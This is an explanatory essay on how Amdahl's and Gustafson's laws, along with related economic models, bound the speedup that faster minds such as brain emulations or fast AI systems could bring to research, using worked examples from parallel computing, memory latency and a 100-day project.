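# Amdahl's law, Gustafson's law and economic models of complementary inputs, applied to faster minds

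## What a faster mind is and what could hold it back

Amdahl's law, Gustafson's law, the CES production function and Baumol's cost disease describe what happens to a whole process when only part of it gets faster. The two laws come from computer engineering, where designers wanted to know how much they would gain from using many processors, and the other two come from economics. The same ideas apply to a mind as capable as a human's that runs 30 or 1,000 times faster. Depending on the model, such a mind might finish a project two and a half times as fast, or do hundreds of times as much work in the time the project used to take. Most of the gap between these estimates comes from what each model assumes about the work that does not speed up.

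### Speed, copies and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster, a speed superintelligence. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reprints a passage in which an emulation at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds, writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and can watch a dropped teacup sink toward the carpet for what it experiences as several hours. Several hours is an overestimate, because a cup falls one metre in a little under half a second, or about 75 minutes at that speed. The emulation's speed doesn't make the cup land sooner, and the thesis takes an afternoon only if it needs nothing except reading and writing; one on the breeding habits of seabirds would still take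 a breeding season.

A mind with a speed multiplier of k thinks k times as fast as a human, with the same quality of thought. If k = 30, it does a month of human thinking in a day and makes as many mistakes as a human would in that month.

AI companies already sell something close to a pure change of speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, a setting for some Claude models, produces text up to 2.5 times faster from the same model, with no change in capabilities. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that AI systems work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, since they could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Writing speed is only a rough measure of speed of thought, because a model that writes ten pages of reasoning where a person needs one is ten times slower than its writing speed suggests.

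Nobody knows how high k could go. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* (If Anyone Builds It), part of the online companion to a 2025 book on superhuman AI, argues for 10,000 on existing hardware. Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire about a hundred times at most, so even if the work of one firing took a thousand switchings in a row, the machine would still be 10,000 times faster. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives a reason to distrust this sort of calculation. A language model has to do perhaps 200 matrix multiplications one after another, and each takes at least 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently. That adds up to 20 milliseconds per token (a word or piece of a word), or 50 tokens a second, which is not far from human reading speed. That figure applied to one way of building and using chips. Er (2026), in *Accelerating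 GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, has since reported up to 750 tokens a second from a leading model on chips made by Cerebras, with no loss of quality. Even that is far below transistor speed, and a k of 1,000 is still an assumption.

Adding copies, meaning more minds that work side by side, is different from speeding up one mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person running at 10 times normal speed would find it 10 times sooner. Ten ordinary people searching at once would finish only a bit sooner than one, unless they found a clever way to divide the search. Copies need a job that splits into parts, and they lose time talking to each other. But a group of different people brings a range of knowledge that one person may lack, however fast.

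The same chips can often run either a faster mind or more minds. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment about AI companies, about ten H100s (a widely used AI chip) can run one researcher at 50 times human speed or 50 researchers at human speed, ignoring the efficiency gained by running slowly. So we can't infer k, which counts only the pace of a single train of thought, from the amount of AI labour in use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the company's research organisation at 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, but that figure adds up the running time of agents, including those that run at the same time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists processing speed and lossless copying as separate advantages of digital minds, but its category of speed also includes parallel computation,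 which k excludes.

Quality is harder to replace with speed or numbers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that in the benchmark economic model of research, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. The model therefore implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. One first-year student at k = 1,000 might have a better chance, because they would gain 83 years of experience in a month, but that would depend on how much they learned.

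### Thought-bound and world-bound work

Work is thought-bound when the speed of someone's thinking determines how long it takes, and world-bound when something else does, such as an experiment, a delivery or another person's reply. Proving a theorem is mostly thought-bound, and growing a cell culture is almost entirely world-bound. Amodei adds that many experiments must run in sequence because each builds on the last, so a large project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that greater intelligence can't shorten.

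Many world-bound delays come from people and institutions rather than physics. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, lists legal negotiations between universities over data, visas for trainees, and peer review, in which finding people willing to read a paper can take months. Much of this delay is other people thinking or putting the task off. If the referee also ran at k = 30, the report would arrive sooner. Whether a task is world-bound therefore depends on who has sped up, and one fast mind among ordinary people would wait longer than it would in a society of fast minds.

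The split also varies by field. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that thought accounts for perhaps 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, and so expects AI to speed it up about tenfold. If the other 10% stays as slow as before, no value of k can give more than that. Laboratory science looks much harder to speed up, but some of its delays may also come from a lack of ideas. Amodei's example is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Biologists had known about the underlying bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. Hindsight probably makes that step look smaller than it was, but for some of those years the delay came from nobody having thought of the experiment rather than from waiting for its results.

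### A project of 100 days

Take a research project that lasts 100 days. The researcher spends 60 of them thinking (planning, writing code, working out what the results mean) and 40 waiting for experiments, and never does both at once. Now make the thinker faster and change nothing else. A k of 30 is the speed that Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) put to AI researchers in interviews about a fully automated laboratory. A k of 1,000 is the speed of the imaginary civilisation in If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*

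| Speed multiplier | Thinking | Waiting | Whole project | The wait as the mind experiences it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 days | 40 days | 100 days | 40 days |
| 30 | 2 days | 40 days | 42 days | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 | 86 minutes | 40 days | just over 40 days | 110 years |

Raising the speedup from 30 to 1,000 saves less than two days. At 1,000, the mind has the equivalent of a human lifetime of thinking time before the last result arrives.

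One meaning of "How much faster?" is how much sooner the same job gets done, assuming a fixed workload. In this sense, the project's speedup is about 2.4 at k = 30 and 2.5 at k = 1,000. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the everyday example of a shopper who spends two hours riding a horse to the grocery store and back and one hour picking out food. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, down from three hours.

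The question can also mean how much bigger a job the mind can do in the same time, which is the scaled workload assumption. People with cars generally travel further than a horse rider would, rather than making the same trip in less time. Similarly, a researcher at k = 30 could keep to the 100-day schedule and fit nearly five years' worth of thought into its 60 thinking days. At k = 1,000, it would be 164 years' worth. Whether this produces 30 or 1,000 times as much research depends on how useful the extra thought is when the experiments still fill only 40 days. A theorist could use centuries of it, while someone with one small dataset might run out of useful things to think about by the end of the first week.

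### Three ways to restructure the work

Both readings assume the method of work stays the same. A mind that notices it is spending 95% of its time waiting would presumably try to restructure its work by changing which tasks it does, their order or its methods, instead of doing the same tasks faster.

One way is to think more about each experiment so that fewer are needed. If Anyone Builds It contrasts software engineers, who try things constantly because trying is easy, with the designers of space probes, who plan for years and pack in as many experiments as they can. Suppose the 40 days consist of four ten-day experiments, and a year of careful planning would make one of them unnecessary. A human would spend a year to save ten days. At k = 30, the planning takes 12 calendar days, still slightly more than it saves. At k = 1,000, it takes under nine hours. Going from 30 to 1,000 saved almost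 no time while the method stayed fixed, but here it makes the planning worthwhile.

Another is to overlap thinking with waiting, which helps a slow thinker most. The human researcher could in principle cut the project from 100 days to 60 by doing all the waiting during the thinking, though in practice some of the thinking has to follow the results. At k = 30, only two days of thinking remain, so perfect overlap shortens the project from 42 days to 40. A fast mind can work on something else while it waits, but that is a bigger workload and doesn't make this project end sooner.

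The mind can also choose a different way to reach the goal. Someone who needs a signature from abroad can email a scan instead of posting the paper. Amodei suggests methods that would let researchers learn from cell cultures what they now learn from live animals, and If Anyone Builds It suggests asking a laboratory for one bacterium that makes all the drugs on a list, instead of ordering each drug separately. It also cites the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take 15 years and $3 billion. The project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods and equipment. That late speedup is evidence that people can work around a bottleneck, but the project still took 13 years because most of that time had passed before the improved methods sped up the mapping.

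Views differ on how far restructuring can go. If Anyone Builds It argues that the need for experiments is a much weaker constraint than it looks, partly because old data often already contain the answer. Einstein's theory of gravity, for example, explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already recorded. Amodei expects other constraints to limit intelligence heavily at first, but expects intelligence to get around many of them over time. His counterexample is particle physics, where there are many theories and too little data to choose between them, so being far cleverer might do little except get a bigger accelerator built sooner. The Mercury case is also weaker evidence for what a merely faster mind could do, because it shows what Einstein could get from old observations, and nobody knows whether an average physicist with a thousand years would have got the same.

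### What four models assume about the 40 days

Suppose a job takes 100 days, 40 of them spent waiting. Amdahl's law gives the time saved on a fixed job when one part of it speeds up, so the waiting still takes 40 days however fast the thinker works. Under Gustafson's law, the faster worker takes on a bigger job in the same 100 days, assuming the bigger job needs no more than 40 days of waiting.

A constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function treats thought and experiments as two inputs to research, with a parameter that measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. In this model, extra thought can replace some of the 40 days of experiments. How much it can replace depends on the elasticity, which researchers have to estimate.

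Baumol's cost disease is the tendency of work that does not get more productive to become relatively more expensive as everything around it improves. If the project cannot do without its 40 days of experiments, their share of its total time rises from 40% to 95% at k = 30. Similarly, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' effort.

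## A 1,024-processor computer: Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Computer designers in the 1960s could get more power by building one faster processor or by connecting many ordinary ones. Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, argued for the single fast processor in a three-page conference paper. The paper contains no equations, but the formula now called Amdahl's law comes from its argument.

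About 40% of the instructions a computer executed were housekeeping, meaning they managed data rather than computing with it. That share had barely changed in ten years. The housekeeping steps seemed to have to happen one after another, so extra processors would not speed them up. Amdahl thought designers of a special-purpose machine might halve the share, but probably couldn't cut it to a third of its size. Between 13% and 20% of the original work would therefore still have to be done one step at a time. Even if everything else took no time, the computer could run only five to seven times faster.

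To get the general formula, take a job that needs one unit of time on one processor. A fraction s of that time goes to serial steps, which have to happen in sequence, and the remaining fraction p = 1 − s goes to steps that many processors can share. With N processors, the shared part takes p/N and the serial part still takes s, so

Speedup = 1 / (s + p/N)

As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/s. A program that is 1% serial can never run more than 100 times faster. With 1,024 processors it runs 91 times faster, less than a tenth of the 1,024-fold speedup it would get with no serial work.

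Amdahl argued for a faster processor rather than more processors. A faster processor speeds up the serial steps too, because they are ordinary computing. When the law is applied to a faster mind, s should therefore stand for the share of work that is world-bound, rather than the share that is serial. For example, a proof in which each of 1,000 steps depends on the one before is entirely serial, so a team of mathematicians would gain nothing by dividing it up, but one mathematician at k = 1,000 would finish it 1,000 times sooner.

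Amdahl also expected that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one but do only 1.8 times the work, because they would interfere with each other. Judging by computer prices at the time, doubling the hardware of a single machine might quadruple its performance, but Amdahl conceded that it was hard to know how to use the extra hardware. The remaining bottlenecks were hard to remove, or engineers would have removed them already. He was still optimistic, because engineers had overcome all the earlier ones.

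### Three programs at Sandia

By the mid-1980s, manufacturers were selling computers with hundreds or thousands of processors, and Amdahl's law was the standard reason to doubt that anyone could use them well. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (Denning, 1988) reports that Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could make a practical program run more than 200 times faster on a parallel computer than on a single processor. Under Amdahl's law, 200 is the maximum speedup for a program that is half a percent serial. Denning infers from the small prize that Karp thought the limit could be broken.

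The winners, Gustafson, Montry and Benner, worked at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (1988) describes their work on an NCUBE/ten, a machine of 1,024 small processors that each had half a megabyte of memory and communicated by sending messages. They wrote three simulations, of a wave hitting a barrier, an unstable gas flow and a beam bending under a load. Each simulation divides space into a grid, so each processor can compute its own patch and exchange values with its neighbours along the edges.

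They measured the speedup in two ways. In the fixed-workload version, they took a job that fitted on one processor and spread it over all 1,024. The wave simulation had a grid of 192 by 192 points and took a single processor three and a half hours. When the grid was divided among all the processors, each had a patch of only six by six points, and the job took 20 seconds.

In the scaled-workload version, every processor kept a full patch of 192 by 192 points, which made the whole grid 6,144 points on a side. The job took 3.6 hours on the full machine, and the team estimated that one processor would have needed five months.

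| Program | Small job on one processor | Small job on 1,024 processors | Fixed-workload speedup | Scaled-workload speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 3.5 hours | 20 seconds | 637 | 1,020 |
| Gas flow | 31 hours | 3.6 minutes | 519 | 1,009 |
| Beam | 4.5 hours | 32 seconds | 502 | 1,019 |

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988), a short note on the same work, gives slightly different scaled speedups of 1,021 for the beam, 1,020 for the wave and 1,016 for the gas. All of the scaled speedups are partly hypothetical, because they are comparisons with a machine that didn't exist. The big wave job needed 340 megabytes of memory, several hundred times what one processor had, so nobody could run it on one. The team instead measured how much of each processor's time went to overhead and worked out how long a single processor with enough memory would have taken. That seems fair, since the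 arithmetic is the same either way.

The fixed-workload speedups don't depend on such a machine, and they were already well above Karp's 200. They are consistent with Amdahl's law. A speedup of 637 on 1,024 processors corresponds to a serial fraction of 0.06%, which would cap the speedup at about 1,700. Sceptics had usually assumed a serial fraction of several percent, which was much too high for these programs.

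The team removed much of the serial work by restructuring the programs. Loading a program into 512 processors one at a time took 61 seconds, three times as long as the entire small wave job took on 1,024. When each processor passed the program on to others as soon as it had a copy, loading took 1.3 seconds. An early version of the gas program exchanged more than 400 pairs of messages between neighbours at every step of the simulation, and reorganising its data cut that to 48. Amdahl had treated the serial share as stable, and it may have been before programmers had 1,024 idle processors as a reason to reduce it.

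### A bigger job in the same time

Gustafson drew a more radical lesson from the scaled results, proposing to assume that "run time, not problem size, is constant." Outside academic research, people choose the resolution of the grid and the number of steps so that the program finishes in the time they are willing to wait. With a better machine, they usually choose a finer grid rather than run the same job in less time. A finer grid mostly adds work that processors can share, while loading the program, starting up and reading data take roughly as long as before.

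The formula that follows from this, which Gustafson credits to a colleague, Edwin Barsis, starts from the run on the parallel machine. Call the length of that run one unit, with a fraction s′ spent on serial steps and p′ = 1 − s′ on shared ones. A single processor would get through the serial steps in the same time s′, but would need N times as long for the shared steps. It would take s′ + p′N in all, and since the parallel machine took one unit,

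Scaled speedup = s′ + p′N

For a given serial fraction, Gustafson's formula makes speedup rise in a straight line with the number of processors, with no upper limit. Gustafson gives the serial fractions of the three programs as 0.4% to 0.8%, for which the formula gives speedups of 1,020 to 1,016 on 1,024 processors. Each additional percentage point of serial time lowers the speedup by only about ten.

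The wave program nearly meets the assumption that the serial part stays the same size. The small job took 7.5 seconds longer than it would have with a perfect division of the work, and the large one took 44 seconds longer. The overhead grew about sixfold while the job became 1,024 times bigger.

Within days of the Sandia team receiving an award for the work, major newspapers ran stories about a breakthrough and, as Denning recounts, suggested that the team had disproved a basic law of computing. The result appeared to contradict Amdahl's law. For a serial fraction of 0.4%, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 201 on 1,024 processors, but the machine had reached about 1,020.

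### Why the two laws agree

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, showed that the contradiction comes from using "serial fraction" for two different quantities. Amdahl's formula uses the serial work's share of the running time on one processor. Gustafson measured its share of the running time on the parallel machine. The serial work takes the same time in both cases, but it is a much larger share of the parallel run because the rest of the work finishes sooner.

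In Shi's example, a program runs for ten seconds on ten processors, spending six seconds on serial work and four on work shared among them. One processor would need 6 + 4 × 10 = 46 seconds, so the speedup is 4.6, and Gustafson's formula gives the same answer (0.6 + 0.4 × 10). Amdahl's formula uses the serial share of the one-processor time, which is six seconds out of 46, or 13%. With s = 0.13, it also gives 4.6. Using 60%, the serial share on ten processors, wrongly gives 1.6.

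The algebra is short. A single processor would take s′ + p′N, of which s′ is serial, so Amdahl's fractions are

s = s′ / (s′ + p′N) and p = p′N / (s′ + p′N)

Putting these into the bottom of Amdahl's formula gives

s + p/N = (s′ + p′) / (s′ + p′N) = 1 / (s′ + p′N)

because s′ and p′ add up to one. The speedup is one divided by this, or s′ + p′N, which is Gustafson's formula.

This conversion turns Gustafson's 0.4% to 0.8% into 0.0004% to 0.0008%, and Amdahl's law then gives the speedups that the Sandia team reported. *Amdahl's and Gustafson-Barsis laws revisited* (2008) also concludes that the high speedups follow directly from Amdahl's law if the serial time stays constant while the job grows. Denning had made much the same point within months of the Sandia result, using the example of a program that can never exceed a speedup of 200 on a fixed job but would reach about 1,019 on 1,024 processors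 if the job grew with the machine.

Shi also warns that Gustafson's straight line doesn't mean more processors will always help. If the job stays the same, adding processors shortens the shared part and s′ rises, which cancels most of the gain. The line is straight only if the shared work keeps growing as processors are added. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, expresses the same relation by treating Gustafson's law as Amdahl's law for a job whose shared fraction rises as the machine grows.

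So the only disagreement is whether to measure a fixed workload or a scaled one. The fixed workload matters to a doctor waiting for one scan, and the scaled one matters to a weather service that has to publish at six every morning.

### The 100-day project under both laws

In the research project with 60 days of thinking and 40 of waiting, k replaces N and the waiting replaces the serial steps. Amdahl's formula becomes 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/k), which gives the speedup of about 2.4 at k = 30 and a ceiling of 1/0.4 = 2.5.

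Gustafson's law applies if the faster mind, like the human, spends 60% of its time thinking and 40% waiting. The speedup is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.4. In 100 days, the mind waits for 40 days and does 1,800 human days of thinking, which together would take a human 1,840 days. At k = 1,000, the speedup is about 600.

Shi's conversion works here too. Waiting makes up only 2.2% of the 1,840-day project, and with that fraction Amdahl's law gives the same speedup, 18.4. That project's speedup also has a limit, which is 46. At k = 30, the original project takes 42 days, 95% of which is waiting, and with that fraction Gustafson's law gives a speedup of 2.4.

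The figure of 18.4 holds only if the same 40 days of experiments are enough for 30 times as much thought. In a simulation, the serial part stays small because loading a program takes about as long whether the grid is coarse or fine. But a researcher with more ideas usually has more things to test. If the experiments grew in step with the thinking, the mind would complete 2.4 ordinary projects in 100 days, and the scaled speedup would be no better than the fixed one. In an intermediate case, the waiting might double whenever the thinking quadruples. The mind could then fit about five times the original thinking and 90 days of waiting into its 100 days, for a speedup of 3.9, so even this fairly mild growth in the waiting removes most of the advantage of a scaled workload.

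Gustafson's law also counts the work done rather than the value of the result. Denning points out that for many scientific problems the work grows faster than the size of the problem. If a method needs n² operations for a problem of size n, handling a problem twice as large in the same time takes four times as many processors. The usual method for multiplying n-by-n matrices needs about n³ operations, so 1,000 times the work handles matrices ten times as wide. *Supercomputers as a Continous Medium* (2024) uses this example to argue that the idea of scaling up a problem is "inherently subjective", because the speedup depends on whether the problem's size or its amount of work grows with the machine.

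The Sandia programs have the same difficulty. The large wave simulation had a grid 32 times finer in each direction, and a finer grid needs proportionally shorter time steps. Gustafson and colleagues kept the number of steps the same, so the large simulation covered only 1/32 as much of the wave's motion. In the same running time, 1,024 processors could handle a grid only about ten times finer if they had to follow the wave for as long as the small simulation did.

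For the beam, a finer grid needs more rounds of calculation before the answer settles, but the team compared times per 100 rounds. The small beam job took a single processor four and a half hours, while the largest would have needed more than a week to finish, which is hard to reconcile with a constant run time.

Lu separates work that can grow from work whose growth still improves the result, and calls the second kind the "value-scalable fraction" of a workload. Computer graphics has both. Working out which objects are visible at each point on a screen is easy to divide among processors, but once that is done, more computing adds little to the picture. Tracing more light rays keeps improving the picture, but neural networks can now clean up an image made from a few rays, which makes tracing more of them less valuable.

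Thought probably varies in the same way. Someone who checks a calculation 30 times does 30 times the work of someone who checks it once, but gains very little from most of the checks. The value can also grow faster than the work, because a 60-day project might produce nothing useful on a problem that takes five years of continuous thought. The figure of 18.4 does not distinguish between these cases.

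### Processors that outran their memory

The Sandia machine had many processors. A closer match for a faster mind is a single processor that became much faster while its memory did not. A program's data sit mostly in main memory, on separate chips, and the processor has to wait for whatever it requests from there. Patterson (2004) reports in *Why Latency Lags Bandwidth, and What it Means to Computing* that this wait fell from 225 to 52 nanoseconds between 1980 and 2000, about a fourfold improvement. In roughly the same period, the peak rate at which processors executed instructions rose by a factor of 2,250.

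Wulf and McKee (1995), in *Hitting the Memory Wall*, worked out where this might lead. Processors keep copies of some data in a cache, a small memory as fast as the processor itself. If a fraction h of requests find their data in the cache,

Average wait = h × cache time + (1 − h) × main memory time

At least one instruction in five refers to memory. Once the average wait for memory is longer than it takes to execute five instructions, memory alone determines how fast a program runs, and Wulf and McKee write that "making the processor faster won't affect the wall-clock time." If the cache handles 99% of requests, this happens when main memory takes about 400 times as long as the cache. They assumed that processors would keep getting 80% faster every year and memory 7% faster. On those figures, the average wait would pass five processor cycles (ticks of the processor's clock) by 2005 and reach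 98.8 cycles by 2010.

They added that every earlier forecast of an end to faster computers had failed because of some unstated assumption, and that theirs was "probably wrong too." One weak assumption was the rate of progress in processors, which Patterson puts at about 50% a year even for peak speed. In *The Memory Wall Fallacy*, Ertl disputes Wulf and McKee's assumption that programs would always need new data for a fixed share of their requests. The number of first-time requests depends on how much data a program uses and has little to do with how many instructions it executes. A program that computes for a long time on a small amount of data hardly waits for memory, so it keeps benefiting from a faster processor. Other programs are limited by memory speed, and Ertl doesn't dispute that the gap between processor and memory speed was growing.

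Engineers found several ways to reduce the time lost to this delay. They made caches larger and had them fetch data in longer blocks, which grew from 16 bytes on Intel's 486 to 128 on the Pentium 4, because a program that uses one piece of data will probably soon need the data next to it. Programmers also rewrote numerical software to finish with one block of data before moving to the next.

Prefetching goes further: the processor uses patterns in a program's past requests to guess what data it will need next, and fetches them early. If the guess is right, the data are already there when the program needs them. Wrong guesses waste some of the memory's bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver per second. *Workload Behavior Driven Memory Subsystem Design for Hyperscale* (2023), a study of programs in large data centres, found that prefetching hid some of the delay but used significantly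 more bandwidth. Switching off some of the prefetching had made programs run faster when bandwidth was scarcer.

Processors also work ahead. While one instruction waits for data, the processor executes later instructions that don't need that data. In speculative execution, it starts work before the inputs are known or before it's clear that the work is needed. For example, it might predict which way a program will branch, execute the instructions on that path, and discard the results if the prediction is wrong.

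All this has hidden only part of the delay. *Mitigating the Memory Bottleneck with Machine Learning-Driven and Data-Aware Microarchitectural Techniques* (Bera, 2026) describes a prefetcher that learns from its own successes and mistakes and outperforms earlier designs. It still catches only about half of the requests that would otherwise go to main memory, and programs in many fields still spend a significant fraction of their time waiting. Some of the remedies also add delay. *Hermes* (2022) cites an analysis of one Intel processor in which reaching the largest cache takes 55 cycles, which are wasted if the request then has to go on to main memory.

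The hardest delays to hide come from memory requests that depend on one another. Hashemi (2016), in *On-Chip Mechanisms to Reduce Effective Memory Access Latency*, separates requests whose address the processor can already calculate from those whose address depends on data that haven't arrived. The processor can send the first kind early, but it must wait for the data or guess the address before sending the second.

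Experiments that build on each other's results are like the second kind of request. Suppose that in the version of the project with four ten-day experiments, each experiment has two possible results, and the result determines which experiment comes next. At the start, a mind could order every experiment it might need, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 instead of four. All the results would arrive after ten days. At k = 30 the project would take about 12 days instead of 42, a speedup of roughly eight, compared with a ceiling of 2.5 for the original plan. A human who ordered the same 15 experiments would still need 70 days, because thinking takes 60 of them. The plan requires a laboratory that can run 15 experiments at once and a mind that can list the possible results in advance.

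## A time-dilation chamber and an emulated brain

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks how people would use a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* if it existed. The room's door opens once a day, and a year passes inside between openings. Seen from outside, anyone in the room works 365 times faster than normal. Gwern found surprisingly few uses for it.

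Amdahl's law explains much of this, because any work that has to happen outside the room takes as long as before. If Google sent its Android programmers in for a year, they would come back the next day with a lot of new code, which someone would still have to test, review and deliver to customers. A medical researcher inside could read about rats but couldn't run a trial on patients. Even pooling the results of published studies would be hard, because papers often leave out the necessary numbers and the researcher would have to ask their authors for them.

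Computers would also gain little from the room. One server inside could do a year of computing by tomorrow, but if the job splits into parts, 365 servers outside could do the same amount in a day, without anyone having to carry in a year's supply of power. Only long serial calculations need the room, and Gwern wasn't sure that any of them was valuable enough to justify the cost.

Gwern does expect people to pay for a head start. A hedge fund might spend millions to send its analysts in for a year and beat its rivals. Other customers could use the chamber to age wine or study ageing in monkeys. These last two uses don't carry over to a faster mind, because they rely on the chamber speeding up everything inside it. An emulated brain at k = 365 would still have to wait for the wine and the monkeys to age at the usual rate.

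The room is also a bad place to work. Nobody can leave early, there is no doctor unless one goes in, and all the food has to keep for a year. Someone who used it to collect a dozen PhDs in a few weeks might come out aged 40. A researcher whose laptop fails, or who needs one answer by email, could wait most of a year. The worst drawback for research is probably the lack of criticism. Gwern thinks a lone researcher could easily waste the year on a dead end, and that the members of a group might all follow each other into one.

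### What changes for an emulated brain

Gwern argues that an emulated brain would avoid most of these penalties. It doesn't age, and it runs on a computer connected to the internet and to ordinary power stations. When it has to wait, it can switch to another task or slow itself down. Gwern suspects that people who doubt the value of faster thought are picturing something like the room.

We can test this with the 100-day project. Suppose its four ten-day experiments separate five stretches of thinking, each lasting 12 days. In the room, each stretch takes a day outside and a year of the researcher's life, because the door stays shut. The project takes 45 days, a speedup of 2.2, and the researcher ends it more than five years older. An emulation at k = 365 does all the thinking in just under four hours, so the project takes a little over 40 days, a speedup of 2.5. Using the emulation instead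 of the room spares the researcher five years of aging but shortens the project by only about a tenth. The experiments limit the speedup to 2.5 because they still take 40 days, and none of the differences that Gwern lists makes them faster.

The internet connection matters more for work with many small questions. If a project needs 200 facts, and the researcher needs each one to know what to look up next, the room is hopeless because it allows only one look-up a year. An emulation would wait about a second for each web page. At k = 365, as Gwern points out, that second feels like six minutes, so waiting for 200 pages would feel like 20 hours, while less than four minutes would pass outside.

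People take longer to answer questions. At k = 365, an emulation waits a subjective year for a colleague to reply the next day, and a weekly meeting happens once every seven subjective years. One fast mind among ordinary people would therefore still be quite isolated, and Gwern's warning about blind alleys would apply to it almost as much as to someone in the chamber. Other fast minds could supply the missing criticism if they knew different things, but copies of a single mind would share its blind spots.

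Ageing doesn't go away completely either. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Hanson (2016) describes a society of emulated brains, or "ems". He expects a mind to become less flexible as it adapts to particular surroundings, so that after a few centuries of experience it can no longer compete with younger minds. At k = 1,000, three centuries of experience take under four months of calendar time. An employer could start again from a stored younger copy, but that copy would lack everything the older mind had learned since the copy was made.

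Gwern's suspicion about the doubters also doesn't fit all of them. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another of the reading-group posts on Bostrom's book, the technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks faster human thought couldn't speed up progress very much, because progress would quickly come to depend on slower processes. His argument doesn't depend on locked doors or short lives, so it applies equally to an emulation with a good internet connection, unless the emulation can find ways to avoid the slow processes.

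### Living fast in a slow world

*Superintelligence 5* summarises two ways Bostrom suggested for a fast mind to deal with slow physical objects. It could become virtual and work on digital objects instead, or it could become very tiny and handle physical objects more quickly. Hanson works out both ideas in detail for "kilo-ems", which run at k = 1,000 and which he thinks would be typical.

Kilo-ems would work mostly in virtual offices and mostly with other ems. Conversation feels natural only if the delay is shorter than the speakers' reaction time. Hanson puts the limit for a comfortable meeting at about 15 kilometres, because light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel that far and back, which a kilo-em experiences as a tenth of a second. Between London and New York, the delay would feel like at least 37 seconds. Hanson therefore expects ems to crowd into dense cities and to settle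 at a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it.

Moving things around would be worse, since a half-hour delivery across a city would feel like three weeks. Kilo-ems would therefore make as much as possible close to where they need it. Any bodies they used would be about a millimetre tall, because a mind most easily controls a body that moves at its own pace, and small limbs move faster than large ones. Gravity would seem weaker to them and wind stronger.

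These are early proposals for restructuring, and nobody has an emulation to try them on. Tiny bodies would reduce only some of a laboratory's delays. Suppose that half of the example project's 40 days of waiting is people carrying, mixing and assembling things, and the other half is cells growing. If millimetre-sized workers did the handling 1,000 times faster, the waiting would fall from 40 days to about 20, because the cells would still grow at the same rate. The project's ceiling on its speedup would double from 2.5 to 5.

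A fast mind can stay busy by choosing digital work, but it may not achieve its original goal. If it set out to cure a disease and took up programming because laboratory work is slow, it could write a great deal of software without finding a cure.

Gwern derives another way to restructure from Amdahl's law. If software tools keep getting faster and the person using them doesn't, the person's share of the total time approaches 100%. A firm in a hurry then has a reason to give the person's part to an AI as soon as the AI can use the tools even slightly better. In high-frequency trading, Gwern's example, firms have removed people from the process because firms that kept them couldn't compete. Replacing people shortens only the delays caused by their slowness, but the earlier examples of visas and peer review suggest there are many of those.

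Hanson expects an em economy to double every few weeks, but *The Age of Em* lists as a "growth myth" the idea that faster ems would greatly increase growth. He attributes the growth mainly to factories that can make workers as quickly as they make machines. Speed may matter less partly because of its cost. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed, so a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, would cost about as much as 1,000 ems at human speed. An employer would pay for the faster em when one mind has to do the whole job. Hanson expects managers and programmers to be fast, and thinks a very fast programmer might spend a subjective lifetime on one software system.

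### Mathematics, with almost nothing to wait for

Pure mathematics needs no cells or deliveries. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered it in a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post that criticises a forecast of very rapid AI progress. Greenblatt imagined emulating the 1,000 best mathematicians, making a billion copies of each and running them all at 1,000 times human speed. Greenblatt expected mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times faster, assuming that mathematics needs no significant computing power.

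This far exceeds the tenfold speedup Duraisamy expects in mathematics. Even if only 0.1% of the work did not speed up, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of just 500 at k = 1,000. But the slow part of mathematics presumably consists mostly of waiting for other mathematicians, and in Greenblatt's example they are sped up too.

Steve Newman, who wrote the post, replied that speed and numbers may not help much when the work depends on quality. Greenblatt answered that this limit can't slow down minds as good as the people they replace. If people would take ten years to do something without waiting for anything outside, emulations of them running ten times faster would take one. That seems right for any single piece of work, but the example also assumes that the whole community stays productive. At k = 1,000, its members would live through a thousand years of mathematics in each calendar year,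 with hardly any contact with the rest of us. Gwern thinks that a group of academics shut away for a millennium would very probably waste it. The group could check its proofs by computer, but that wouldn't show which questions are worth asking.

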